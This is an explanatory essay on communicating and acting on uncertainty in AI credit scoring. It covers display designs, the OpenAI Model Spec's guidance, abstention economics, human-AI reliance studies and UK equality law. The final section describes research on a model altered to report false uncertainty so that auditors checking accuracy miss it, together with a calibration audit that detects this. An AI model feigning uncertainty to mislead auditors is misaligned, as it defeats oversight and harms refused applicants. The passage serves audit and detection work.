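An officer may take "unusually short" as a bad sign and refuse the migrant, as a language model may when told an applicant is unusual. The data don't support that inference, since the range extends below 6% as well as above it.

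Uncertainty about a default probability doesn't by itself make a loan less profitable on average. Suppose the true default rate for people like the applicant is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. The expected profit is $80 at 2% and zero at 10%, which averages $40, the same as if the lender knew the rate was 6%.

This holds only if 6% is right on average. It may be too low for an applicant who is unfamiliar because the lender has always refused people like her, as Monedo's experience with refused applicants suggests. That reason does not apply to an applicant whose credit history is short because she has just arrived in the country. The statement should give the reason an applicant is unfamiliar, if the lender knows it, and should call the estimate too low only when there is evidence of that.

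### Warning everyone

A warning on every recommendation would be true, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which ones to check. ChatGPT has a similar notice, quoted by Michael and colleagues, saying that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have unreliable scores. If the lender attaches a warning to all 1,000, 5% of the warnings are for unreliable scores, the same rate an officer would find by picking applications at random. If the lender instead warns about 45 of the 50 and, by mistake, about 48 of the other 950, the share rises to 48%. An officer with time for 93 careful reviews would then find 45 of the unreliable scores, compared with about five if every application carried a warning.

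The same thing happens to a forecaster who always states the average default rate. Suppose 800 applicants have a 2% chance of default and 200 have a 22% chance, so that the average is 6%. One forecaster gives everyone 6%, and another gives each applicant the correct figure:

| Forecaster | Calculation | Brier score | Expected profit with a 10% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6% | 0.06 × 0.94 | 0.0564 | $40,000 |
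| Correct figures | 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.22 × 0.78 | 0.0500 | $64,000 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier scores are close. But the first leads the lender to approve all 1,000 applicants, while the second leads it to refuse the 200 who would lose it money. A model that hedged every answer in the same way would resemble the first forecaster. Its warnings would be true, but they would never improve a decision.

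### Numbers, phrases, flags and blanks

A display can express the doubt in numbers or words, show a coloured flag, or withhold the prediction. The table applies these designs to the migrant and to two applicants who resemble thousands of past borrowers. The figures are again invented.

| Display | 6%, 4,000 similar loans | Migrant: 6%, 40 similar loans | 50%, 5,000 similar loans |
|---|---|---|---|
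| Number with range | 6% (5% to 7%) | 6% (1% to 17%) | 50% (49% to 51%) |
| Phrase | "Default is unlikely" | "Default is probably unlikely" | "Could go either way" |
| Flag for high entropy | 6% | 6% | 50%, yellow flag |
| Flag for few similar loans | 6% | 6%, yellow flag | 50% |
| Prediction withheld if few similar loans | 6% | No prediction | 50% |

Numbers preserve the most information, and the officer can compare them directly with the cutoff. But they take some training to read, and a range can look precise while leaving out sources of doubt, such as the difference between new arrivals and the 40 past borrowers.

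Phrases are easier to read than numbers, but they blur the distinction the lender needs. One loan officer may read "unlikely" as a 5% chance of default and another as 20%, which are on opposite sides of the lender's cutoff. "Probably unlikely" is worse, because it does not separate the chance of default from the doubt about that chance.

A yellow flag is quick to notice, but its value depends on what triggers it. Sargeant and colleagues propose showing one when entropy exceeds a threshold. Because entropy depends only on the score, a threshold of 0.5 would flag the applicant with the well-supported 50% score but not the migrant. A flag based on the number of similar loans would correctly mark the migrant, but the officer still wouldn't know what was unusual about her.

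Withholding the prediction prevents the officer from relying on a poorly supported number. It also removes whatever information the 6% contains, and Sargeant and colleagues note that a person deciding alone has no better access to the future outcome than the model. They prefer the flag on legal grounds but are unsure whether flags lead to better decisions. Their comparison assumes that officers have learned what the flag means, which a lender can't take for granted.

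The best of these designs for unfamiliar applicants is probably a flag that opens the full statement, because most applications need no extra text. No experiment described below tested that combination.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

If a language model writes the recommendation, its developer's rules affect the wording. OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version, they should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, change what the user does, and do so more explicitly when they are less certain or a mistake would be more serious. Under those principles, the full statement is better than "6%, approve".

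The default wording for doubt is less suitable for credit. OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in everyday language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them. The same guideline also recommends round numbers and, where appropriate, ranges for uncertain quantities. An applicant's probability of default could fall under either instruction, since it is both the quantity the officer wants and a measure of uncertainty. A lender can settle this by asking for numbers in its prompt. Users and developers can override most of the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

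OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking works for questions such as what the population of Paraguay is. For a loan, suppose for illustration that the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −5. If q is the chance of being right, a confident answer has an expected value of 2q − 5(1 − q), and a hedged one q − (1 − q), so the confident answer is better whenever q is above 80%. By this standard, the model should confidently predict that the migrant will repay whether her default probability is 6% or 17%, even though a lender with a 10% cutoff should approve her at 6% and refuse her at 17%.

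The Spec also leaves open how its rule on financial advice applies to credit recommendations. Under that rule, models should inform the user without giving definitive advice that a licensed professional would be better placed to give, and should add a short disclaimer. The Spec's example is someone who asks whether to buy a company's stock. A loan officer is already the professional, so a recommendation to consult one would be another warning that appears on every application.

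OpenAI's example of fairness is a mathematical proof that must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The case is harder when two applicants have identical salaries and debts but one is a migrant with a shorter credit history. Applying the same standard to both could mean using the same wording, or reporting how much evidence supports each estimate, which would mean stating more doubt about the migrant's.

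The Spec supports the last part of the full statement, because it allows a model that lacks information to state its assumptions and suggest what would improve the answer. It does not require the model to say whether the doubt comes from noisy data or scarce data, although it lists limited knowledge and unpredictable future events as separate sources of uncertainty.

### How people use displayed confidence

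*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested showing a model's confidence to people making loan decisions. The study recruited 288 people online, most with little experience of judging loans. Each participant practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided on eight more without it, earning a small bonus for every correct decision. One group worked without the model. The other five saw the model's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its test accuracy of 83%, and four of these groups also received some form of explanation.

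The odds that a participant agreed with the model were 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high. For example, if people followed 60% of low-confidence recommendations, they would follow about 84% of high-confidence ones. Participants also rated the high-confidence cases 0.41 points easier on a seven-point scale.

Confidence was a bad guide to accuracy in this experiment. The high-confidence recommendations were right in two of four cases and the low-confidence ones in three of four. A participant who followed every recommendation would have been right five times out of eight, while one who followed the confident recommendations and reversed the others would have been right three times.

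The confidence numbers were easy to misread. Cau and Spano calculated them from the model's epistemic uncertainty, and the low ones ranged from 9% to 43%. Someone who took 9% as the chance that the recommendation was right should have done the opposite. Such a score needs an explanation of what it measures, just as the migrant's range does.

The effect on agreement may also be smaller than it looks. High and low confidence appeared on different applications, so participants may have agreed more often with high-confidence advice partly because those applications looked clearer to them too. A two-step procedure, in which people decide alone and then again after seeing the model's advice, would have helped by showing who changed their mind. Cau and Spano associate this procedure with Green and Chen, whose 2019 work also used a loan task.

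Studies of other tasks also suggest that displayed confidence affects people's trust more than their accuracy. Cau and Spano describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people predicted others' incomes. Participants trusted the model more when its confidence was higher, but there was no evidence that their predictions became more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes this to people also struggling with the cases in which the model had low confidence, so that when they knew to doubt the model, they had no better prediction of their own.

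*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence score the AI displayed, but it cautions that this may not hold for high-risk decisions or tasks that require special knowledge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared three groups, with about 200 people in total. Participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. Explaining the AI's uncertainty made no significant difference to their confidence.

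### The case against showing more

These results support an objection to the full statement. Officers may misread or ignore it, and reading it leaves them less time for the application.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports, in a review of earlier research, that hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. Experts may also disregard a model's output. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment with a sample of 19,545 at a selective US college, admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. Which score they saw made little difference to their decisions. The experiment did not test statements of confidence, but an officer who pays little attention to a score is unlikely to study its uncertainty range.

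Extra text can also do harm. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's accuracy on a difficult task in three stages. Accuracy was 37.0% when they worked alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also read an explanation, even though the explanation made them more confident.

A warning improves officers' decisions only if the wrong recommendations it leads them to reject outnumber the right ones. Suppose a model gives 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, and 80 are right. Officers who follow 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones make 64 correct decisions by following right recommendations and 4 by rejecting wrong ones, for a total of 68. If general hedging reduces both shares to 60%, they make 48 + 8 = 56. If a selective warning reduces only the share of wrong recommendations they follow, to 50%, they make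 64 + 10 = 74.

The objection is therefore strong against vague or universal warnings, but weaker against a statement tied to evidence about one applicant. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions, cites earlier findings that communicating uncertainty can bring trust closer to what a system deserves and reduce over-reliance. The people in the income experiment had no further evidence to consult, whereas the officer can follow the full statement's instruction to ask for a foreign credit report or bank statements.

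Leaving out the doubt also causes a problem specific to unfamiliar applicants. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance of an AI's answers more than its stated confidence did. An officer who has watched a model do well on 500 salaried locals will probably trust its 6% for the migrant too, although that record is little evidence of the model's accuracy for her. Unless the recommendation includes a statement about the evidence, he will see no warning of this on the screen.

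A lender can test the wording before it has any repayment data by randomly assigning officers to see either the bare version or the full version. If the full version works, officers who see it will follow the model about as often as the other group on familiar applicants and ask for more documents on unfamiliar ones. If they follow it less often on all applicants, they are reading the statement as a general warning. If they refuse more unfamiliar applicants without asking for more documents, they are treating a lack of evidence as a sign of risk.

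## What to do with an uncertain application

A lender with a doubtful application can approve it, refuse it, ask the applicant for more evidence, refer it to a person or offer a smaller loan. Software that just compares a default probability with a cutoff can only recommend approval or refusal. The other three options cost money because staff spend time on the case, applicants lose patience and borrow elsewhere, or a smaller loan earns less interest. They are worth paying for only if the lender could learn something from them that would change its decision.

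### Chow's rule

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces the theory of abstention to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs d. If p is the probability of default, the model should abstain when

max(p, 1 − p) < 1 − d

With d at 0.1, it abstains on every applicant whose estimated chance of default is between 10% and 90%. If d is 0.5 or more, it never abstains, because the expected loss from guessing is no greater than the loss from abstaining.

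The two mistakes in lending have different costs. Suppose a repaid loan earns $800 and a default costs $6,000. Approving a defaulter then costs $6,000, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs the $800 the lender could have earned. Under the same logic, the lender should abstain when

min(6,000 × p, 800 × (1 − p)) > cost of abstaining

If abstaining costs $500, the lender refers every applicant whose default risk is between 8.3% and 37.5%. Counting only $50 of staff time widens that range to between 0.8% and 94%, which covers nearly all applicants. This result is absurd, because $50 would be the full cost only if reviewers never made mistakes. A reviewer can't foresee which of ten similar people will lose their job, so the cost of abstaining has to include the defaults and lost customers that remain after the review.

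Chow's rule also uses only p, so it treats a well-supported 10% the same as a poorly supported one. To tell them apart, the lender has to consider what a review could reveal about each applicant.

### What a review is worth

If a lender earns $800 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default, a loan is worth 800 − 6,800 × p dollars on average, where p is the probability of default. The lender breaks even when p is 11.8%. A loan to an applicant scored at 10% is worth $120 on average, so the lender should approve it.

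Now suppose her 10% is a mixture. There is a 5/7 chance that she is a 4% risk and a 2/7 chance that she is a 25% risk, which averages 10%. A review would reveal which:

| True default probability | Chance | Value of lending | Decision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5/7 | $528 | Approve |
| 25% | 2/7 | −$900 | Refuse |

The lender earns an average of $377 with the review (5/7 × $528) and $120 without it. The review is therefore worth up to $257, the average loss it avoids (2/7 × $900).

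Reviewing an application is useful only when the applicant's possible risk levels lie on both sides of the break-even point, because otherwise the review can't change the lender's decision. If the lender knows that her risk is exactly 10% and the review can't reveal anything more about her, the review is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing if her risk might be 8% or 11%, since the lender would approve her either way.

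Reviews can also identify good borrowers whom the cutoff would exclude. If the same two possibilities average 15%, the chance that she is a 4% risk is 10/21, and the lender would refuse her without a review. A perfect review is worth 10/21 × $528, or $251, because the lender would approve her if it showed that she was a 4% risk.

These figures fall quickly when reviewers make mistakes. For the applicant at 10%, suppose the reviewer recognises a 4% risk and a 25% risk equally often, and the lender always follows the reviewer's advice:

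| Reviewer is right | Value of the review |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | $257 |
| 80% | $130 |
| 60% | $3 |
| 50% | −$60 |

A reviewer who is right 60% of the time adds almost nothing, even before the lender pays for the review. Delay also costs money, since even a perfect review loses a quarter of the $377, or $94, if a quarter of applicants go elsewhere while they wait.

A smaller loan limits the damage, but repaying it reveals little about one person. If the applicant at 10% repays a small loan, her default probability falls only to 9%, because most people with a 25% default probability repay too. This can still matter near the cutoff. Suppose the mixture averages 12.5% and a full loan loses $50 on average. A loan a tenth of the size loses $5. If she repays it, her default probability falls to 11.3%, and the next full loan earns about $33 on average. That covers the $5 loss if she comes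 back, provided that people repay small loans about as reliably as large ones.

If no review is available, a risk-neutral lender, which cares only about average profit, approves the applicant with a 10% estimated default risk whether or not that estimate is doubtful. Doubt about the estimate affects how much the lender should pay for more information before it affects the decision.

### When many applicants share the same doubt

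Limited capital can change the decision. Suppose the lender can fund only a fixed number of loans, and the least profitable one on its list is worth $200. It should turn down the applicant worth $120 unless it can review her first. The review is still worth up to $234, because if it shows that her risk is 4%, the lender can fund her instead of a less profitable loan.

Risk aversion matters less than it seems for a single loan. A loan to someone known to be at 10% and a loan to someone at 4% or 25% both earn $800 nine times in ten and lose $6,000 one time in ten, so even a cautious lender has no reason to prefer the first. The difference appears when the lender makes many such loans and the same mistake affects all of them. Take 1,000 applicants scored at 10%:

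| | Each known to be at 10% | Either all at 4% or all at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Standard deviation of profit | $65,000 | $648,000 |
| Chance of an overall loss | 3% | 29% |

In the second column, the loss would be about $900,000. If a loss that size could ruin a lender, the lender should limit how much it lends to the group, even though each loan looks profitable on its own.

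The right response depends on whether the uncertainty is about individual applicants or the whole group. If some of the 1,000 applicants have a 4% risk of default and others 25%, the errors largely cancel, and the portfolio is no riskier than one where every applicant is known to have a 10% risk. Bank statements or an interview may show which applicants are riskier, so it makes sense to ask for evidence or refer the application to a reviewer. If nobody knows how often people in this group repay, reading one more file won't help unless the reviewer has seen how such people repay elsewhere. Otherwise, the lender can learn this only from loan outcomes.

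### Do people do better on referred cases?

Referring hard cases to a person assumes that the person will judge them better than the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024), a thesis on fraud detection, contrasts two ways of choosing which cases to refer. Rejection learning uses only the model's confidence. Learning to defer also estimates how accurate each reviewer would be, and assigns the case to the model or reviewer most likely to be right. Pearson adds limits on how many cases each reviewer can handle. A lender with time for 100 reviews should likewise choose the applications where a review would help most, rather than those where the model is least certain.

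But estimates of the reviewer's accuracy also rely on past cases, and few of those involve unfamiliar applicants. One of Pearson's systems therefore sends cases unlike the training data straight to people. This design assumes, without testing, that people judge such cases better than the model does, and the experts in the experiments were simulated.

How well referral works also depends on the signal that triggers it. Doku tested abstention on film ratings, online shopping and hospital data. When data were missing, accuracy on the remaining cases rose almost steadily as the system abstained more. When tastes changed over time, abstaining where there were few past observations was no more reliable than abstaining at random. Abstaining when the models in an ensemble disagreed worked better but didn't solve the problem. None of the data concerned loans, but a lender that refers only applicants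 with few similar past loans would miss the restaurant workers, because the data contain many loans like theirs, all from good years.

*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) describes the best-known field experiment on human discretion in lending. It involved trade credit, which suppliers give when they let business customers pay later. All 428 suppliers received recommended credit lines from the same neural-network scoring service, and half, chosen at random, also got a slider to adjust each recommendation to reflect what they knew about the customer. An earlier draft, *Machine + Man* (2019), reports that payment defaults fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The improvement was mostly among private firms without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had the least information. For private firms with accounts, the slider made no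 detectable difference.

This is encouraging for unfamiliar applicants, but the experiment didn't test referral. The suppliers chose which customers to adjust, and they may have skipped the ones they knew nothing about. They also dealt regularly with these customers, unlike a loan officer reading a stranger's file. The control group could still depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Outcomes covered only two months. The draft also reports worse payment among customers whom many suppliers competed for, while the published abstract reports only that the effects were more pronounced in competitive markets.

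Newer evidence from ordinary business loans is less favourable. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender whose loan officers see an AI recommendation, interview the applicant for about half an hour and then decide. For loans approved in 2024, they compared the profit under the officer's terms with the profit the AI's terms would have produced. On average, the officers' changes lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, though they raised it in 52% of cases. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, and the officers overrode it.

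Chen and colleagues also found that officers added more value when their notes contained information the model lacked, such as whether relatives would support the business or why the borrower was being sued. They added less when they knew the borrower personally, were behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved, or had no experience of the borrower's industry. The last finding is a problem for referral, because an applicant from a trade the lender has never served may be as unfamiliar to the officer as to the model. The study wasn't randomised, and it leaves out applications that officers refused, so it doesn't count any losses they prevented by refusing them.

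In a randomised experiment at one of the ten largest US car lenders, loans underwritten by machine performed better than loans underwritten by people. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, who ran the experiment, present it in their slides for *Rise of the Machines*, and CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* reports that it covered 2 million applications in 40 states. Chen and colleagues report that the human underwriters had an incentive to win business by setting prices too low, and that they handled recorded information worse in complex cases. The slides also cite earlier research suggesting that people can pick up more nuanced information when credit files are thin. Complex applications and those with thin files may both be uncertain, but the case for sending them to a person is much stronger when the file is thin.

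Tian Lu's field experiment on loan evaluations suggests that evaluators' overrides are more useful when they can see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators who saw these factors didn't disagree much more often, but they chose better which recommendations to override. Their overrides were most useful when the factors seemed to contradict each other. In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that the gains from human involvement came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Human involvement reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals that ended in default. The interview gives no figures, so it doesn't show whether the gains would cover the cost of the reviews.

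A lender can test how well its reviewers tell good risks from bad by recording their decision on every flagged application, then approving a small random share regardless of those decisions. The random approvals let it see whether people the reviewers would have refused repay their loans. Suppose that, among the randomly approved applicants, 4% of those the reviewers would have approved default, compared with 25% of those they would have refused. This would show that the reviewers can tell good risks from bad. If both groups default at 10%, the reviews don't help the lender decide whom to approve.

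### Lending past the cutoff

A lender that refuses every uncertain applicant never finds out whether it was right. Suppose a model predicts that 15% of a group will default, so the lender refuses them all. If the true rate is 4%, refusal is a mistake, but next year's training data will again contain no loans to this group, so nothing in it will correct the model's estimate. Mistaken approvals, by contrast, soon show up as defaults. Researchers use "exploration" to mean making some decisions that look unprofitable because their outcomes will improve later decisions.

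Suppose 1,000 people in such a group will apply over several years. Either all of them have a 4% chance of default or all have a 25% chance, and the average of 15% again implies a 10/21 chance that the lower rate is correct. The lender could approve the first 100 and wait for the results. Those loans lose $22,000 on average, but they would almost certainly show which rate is correct, since the lender expects about 4 defaults at the lower rate and 25 at the higher one. If the rate is 4%, the lender approves the other 900 and earns $528,000 on the whole group. If it is 25%, the lender stops with a loss of $90,000. The trial therefore earns about $204,000 on average, compared with nothing if the lender refuses everyone.

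The trial works because the applicants' risks are correlated. That correlation makes lending to all 1,000 at once dangerous, but it also lets the lender learn something about the rest from the first 100. If each applicant had her own independent risk of 4% or 25%, the trial would only confirm the average of 15%.

A lender making trial loans to an unfamiliar group needs roughly 860 of them to estimate a default rate near 10% to within two percentage points. It also has to wait for the loans to fall due, and by then the economy may have changed. It should choose trial applicants at random from those it would otherwise refuse, because if staff pick the most promising ones, the whole group will look safer than it is.

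### Second looks in South Africa

In *Expanding Credit Access* (working paper 2008, journal article 2010), Karlan and Zinman tested lending to applicants who missed the cutoff at eight branches of a South African consumer lender. The lender specialised in small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. The median loan in the experiment was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income.

Over two months in 2004, the branches approved 1,405 new applicants in the usual way. Loan officers sorted the rejected applicants into 705 clear refusals, for reasons such as suspected fraud or very poor credit histories, and 787 marginal ones. A computer then told staff to approve some of the marginal applicants, chosen at random. The chance was 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse ones. In all, 325 people got this second look. Staff had a financial incentive to avoid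 bad loans and lent to only 53% of them, which produced 172 loans:

| | Marginal loans | Ordinary first loans |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 172 | 1,405 |
| Repaid in full | 71.5% | 76.4% |

The lender still earned about $32 on each marginal loan, by Karlan and Zinman's cautious estimate. This is plausible because interest came to 47% of the loan over four months. At that rate, the lender would have broken even before staff costs if 32% of borrowers (0.47 / 1.47) had repaid nothing. J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, also describes the marginal loans as profitable, but substantially less so than loans to more creditworthy applicants.

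The lender made money while learning about people just past its cutoff, but it learned nothing about the 705 clear refusals. Because staff chose which of the 325 received a loan, the 71.5% figure probably overstates how well all marginal applicants would have repaid. These people were also marginal by the lender's ordinary standards, not because a model had flagged a lack of similar borrowers. A bank that charges 15% a year would break even at a far lower default rate, so a similar trial there could easily lose money.

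At the other extreme, Monedo's random approvals in Spain gave evidence about the whole range of applicants, but about 1,300 of the borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments.

### The borrowers who default

A second look had mostly good average effects for the applicants in South Africa. Six to twelve months later, those who had received one were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work than the other marginal applicants, and 5.8 percentage points less likely to report hunger in the household. They were also about 7 percentage points more likely to have a credit score one and two years on, with no detectable effect on the score itself. A trial loan to someone with a thin file can therefore also give other lenders data they lack. The combined measure of depression and stress got worse, but that result was only marginally significant.

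These averages can hide serious harm to the borrowers who didn't repay in full, about 49 of the 172. The lender reported defaulters to credit bureaus, had collection agents phone them frequently, took some to court and had money deducted from wages. Defaulters made up only 15% of the people who got a second look, so the average effect could be positive even if every defaulter ended up worse off. Some would have struggled without the loan too, but the experiment can't show how many.

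The applicants didn't know that a computer had randomised part of the decision. A lender running such a trial gains information for its future business, while the borrowers who default bear much of the cost. The lender can take on more of that cost itself by keeping trial loans small, telling applicants that the loan is part of a trial, and writing off defaults without going to court. But people who know that the lender won't pursue them may repay less often, and the trial would then overstate the risk of ordinary lending. Reporting only the trial loans that were repaid to credit bureaus would spare defaulters a bad record, but it would make the group look safer to other lenders than it is.

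## Who is flagged as uncertain, and what the law requires

A lender can apply the same uncertainty rule to everyone and still refer some groups to a reviewer far more often than others. Estimates are less certain for groups with fewer past loans, so their members wait longer and have to supply more documents. In the UK, this difference can make the rule unlawful unless the lender can justify it. US and EU law regulate credit models in general and give rights to refused applicants, but few of their provisions depend on how certain an individual score is.

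### One threshold, two groups

Suppose a lender refers every application for which the estimated default rate has a standard error above 2 percentage points. The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically lies from the true one by chance. For a default rate p among n similar loans:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At a default rate of 8%, an application passes if the lender has made at least 184 similar loans. This lender has made 9,500 loans to long-settled residents and 500 to recent arrivals in the country. Length of credit history counts towards similarity, so loans to one group provide little evidence about the other. Both groups have a default rate of 8% and contain the same mix of applicants:

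| Type of applicant | Share of each group | Past loans to settled residents | Past loans to recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 70% | 6,650 | 350 |
| Less common | 25% | 2,375 | 125 |
| Rare | 4% | 380 | 20 |
| Very rare | 1% | 95 | 5 |

The rule refers 1% of settled residents, those of the very rare type, and 30% of recent arrivals, everyone except the common type. If 1,000 of 10,000 applicants are recent arrivals, they account for 300 of the 390 referrals. The rule does not use applicants' origin as an input, and recent arrivals are no riskier than the other applicants.

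If a quarter of referred applicants go elsewhere while they wait, the lender loses 7.5% of the arrivals and 0.25% of the settled residents. The lender gets no repayment records from the applicants it loses, so next year's estimates for arrivals will be less certain than they could have been.

Raising the limit to 3 percentage points would cut referrals to 5% of arrivals and no settled residents, but it wouldn't improve the estimates. The lender would then decide automatically on arrivals for whom it has only 125 similar loans and whose true default rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%.

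Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores are noisier for minority and low-income applicants, so the same pattern can occur without such a clear division in the data.

### Accuracy among those who are not referred

Abstention also changes the model's accuracy for the people it still decides on. In 2021, Jones and colleagues tested this on images and text and found that abstention could widen the accuracy gap between groups even when it raised average accuracy. Sargeant and colleagues, summarizing this result, note that abstention may even lower accuracy for the groups the model already served worst.

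An invented example with 1,000 applicants in each group shows how this can happen:

| | Familiar group | Unfamiliar group |
|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions | 800, of which 760 are right | 600, of which 420 are right |
| Uncertain predictions | 200, of which 120 are right | 400, of which 300 are right |
| Accuracy without abstention | 88% | 72% |
| Accuracy with abstention | 95% | 70% |

Average accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but the gap between the groups grows from 16 to 25 percentage points. In the unfamiliar group, the model is wrong more often when it is confident than when it is uncertain. That can happen if a characteristic means something different in that group. For example, low debt may be a sign of caution in someone who has lived in the country for decades, but a recent arrival may have little debt only because nobody has offered her a loan yet.

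Jones and colleagues also trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. A lender should therefore compare accuracy between groups before introducing abstention, because an average could hide harm to some groups.

Sargeant and colleagues cite later studies that link uncertain predictions to under-represented groups. They also cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of how bail judges use an algorithm's advice, which they present as evidence about lenders. Most of the judges who overrode the algorithm did no better than chance, or favoured groups that were already better off, while a small minority outperformed it. This is a reason for caution about human review, but it's weaker evidence about loan officers than the lending experiments described earlier, whose results were mixed.

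### Withholding or warning under UK law

The UK's Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in services to the public, including financial services. Sargeant and colleagues use it to compare withholding an uncertain prediction from the officer with showing it under a yellow flag.

They think neither design is likely to count as direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. UK courts have generally required the lender's criterion to match the characteristic very closely, as pregnancy matches sex. Uncertainty depends on many things, including data quality and how well the model fits, so it matches a protected characteristic much less closely.

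Indirect discrimination is more likely. It occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the lender can't show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The 30% and 1% referral rates in the example could be evidence of such a disadvantage if most recent arrivals belong to ethnic minorities.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding the prediction from loan officers is hard to justify. It puts flagged applicants on a separate track, where they wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. The lender's aim would be to avoid wrong decisions, so it would need evidence that officers make fewer mistakes in these cases without the prediction. It would also have to explain why a less discriminatory alternative wouldn't work, such as recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different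 groups, or showing the prediction with a warning.

Sargeant and colleagues consider a warning legally safer because it keeps everyone in the same process and gives the officer more information. The main danger is that an officer refuses an applicant because of the flag when the model recommended approval. Suppose the model recommends approving all the flagged applicants in the example, and officers refuse a fifth of them. Then 60 of every 1,000 recent arrivals would lose a loan because of the flag, compared with 2 of every 1,000 settled residents. A lender with results like these might have to change the flag, train its officers or make them record their reasons.

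This legal advantage is smaller for a lender that automates most of its decisions. Sargeant and colleagues assume that an officer decides every case, flagged or not. If unflagged applicants get an instant answer and flagged ones wait a week for a reviewer, flagged applicants are still on a separate track, even though the reviewer can see the prediction.

Sargeant and colleagues don't claim that warnings lead to better decisions, and they leave to future research whether officers override flagged predictions more often for some groups than for others.

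Their measure of uncertainty, entropy, also affects which groups a lender would flag, because it depends only on the score. A threshold of 0.5 flags applicants with predicted default probabilities between 11% and 89%, so it would flag nobody in the two-group example, where everyone has a predicted probability of 8%.

Sargeant and colleagues expect entropy to be higher for under-represented groups because their credit records are noisier or incomplete. When defaults are rare, the opposite can happen. For example, two groups might each have a 5% default rate. The first group has informative credit records, so the model gives 90% of its members a default probability of 2% and the rest 32%. The second group's records are uninformative, so the model gives everyone in it 5%. The rule then flags a tenth of the first group and nobody in the second. If the default rate were 20%, the model would give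 everyone in the second group 20%, and the rule would flag them all. The argument about indirect discrimination applies to either kind of threshold, but a lender that uses entropy has to check which group it puts at a disadvantage.

UK data protection law, by contrast, has let lenders make most decisions entirely by computer since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, provided that they tell applicants and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved. A lender could therefore avoid them by having an officer accept flagged predictions with little review, although it is unclear whether this would count as meaningful involvement. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's entropy, whether the officer agreed with the prediction and why.

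Both UK laws can protect an individual applicant, but neither gives her a right to know how uncertain her score was. Public bodies must also check a system for bias before they use it, a duty that private lenders don't have.

### Pretending to be uncertain

A lender could also claim to be uncertain about people it doesn't want as customers. It would put them through a long, demanding review until many gave up, and its records would show few outright refusals. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a lender could alter a model to report this false uncertainty without making it less accurate, so an auditor who checks only accuracy would not notice.

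A calibration audit can reveal the deception by comparing the reported probabilities with actual defaults. Suppose there is good evidence that 200 applicants each have a 4% chance of default, but the lender makes the model report 40% so that they count as uncertain. If all 200 receive loans, about 8 will default, rather than the 80 expected at 40%.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this on a credit dataset. They lowered the model's confidence for people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, a group that made up 2.16% of the data. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.7% to 91.8%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.009 to 0.029. In the confidence range the group had been moved into, the calibration error was 11 percentage points.

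An auditor who looked only at the overall ECE could easily miss this, because 0.029 is ordinary for a credit model. Tiwari's ECE was 0.059 even after correction. The error is much easier to see within the band, and the audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose checks every band separately.

The lender might show the auditor a model it doesn't use, or refuse to reveal its model. The audit therefore relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender commits to one model, runs it on the auditor's test cases and proves that the calibration error in each band is below an agreed limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. The proof for the credit model took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes per test case, so 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes and 28 gigabytes.

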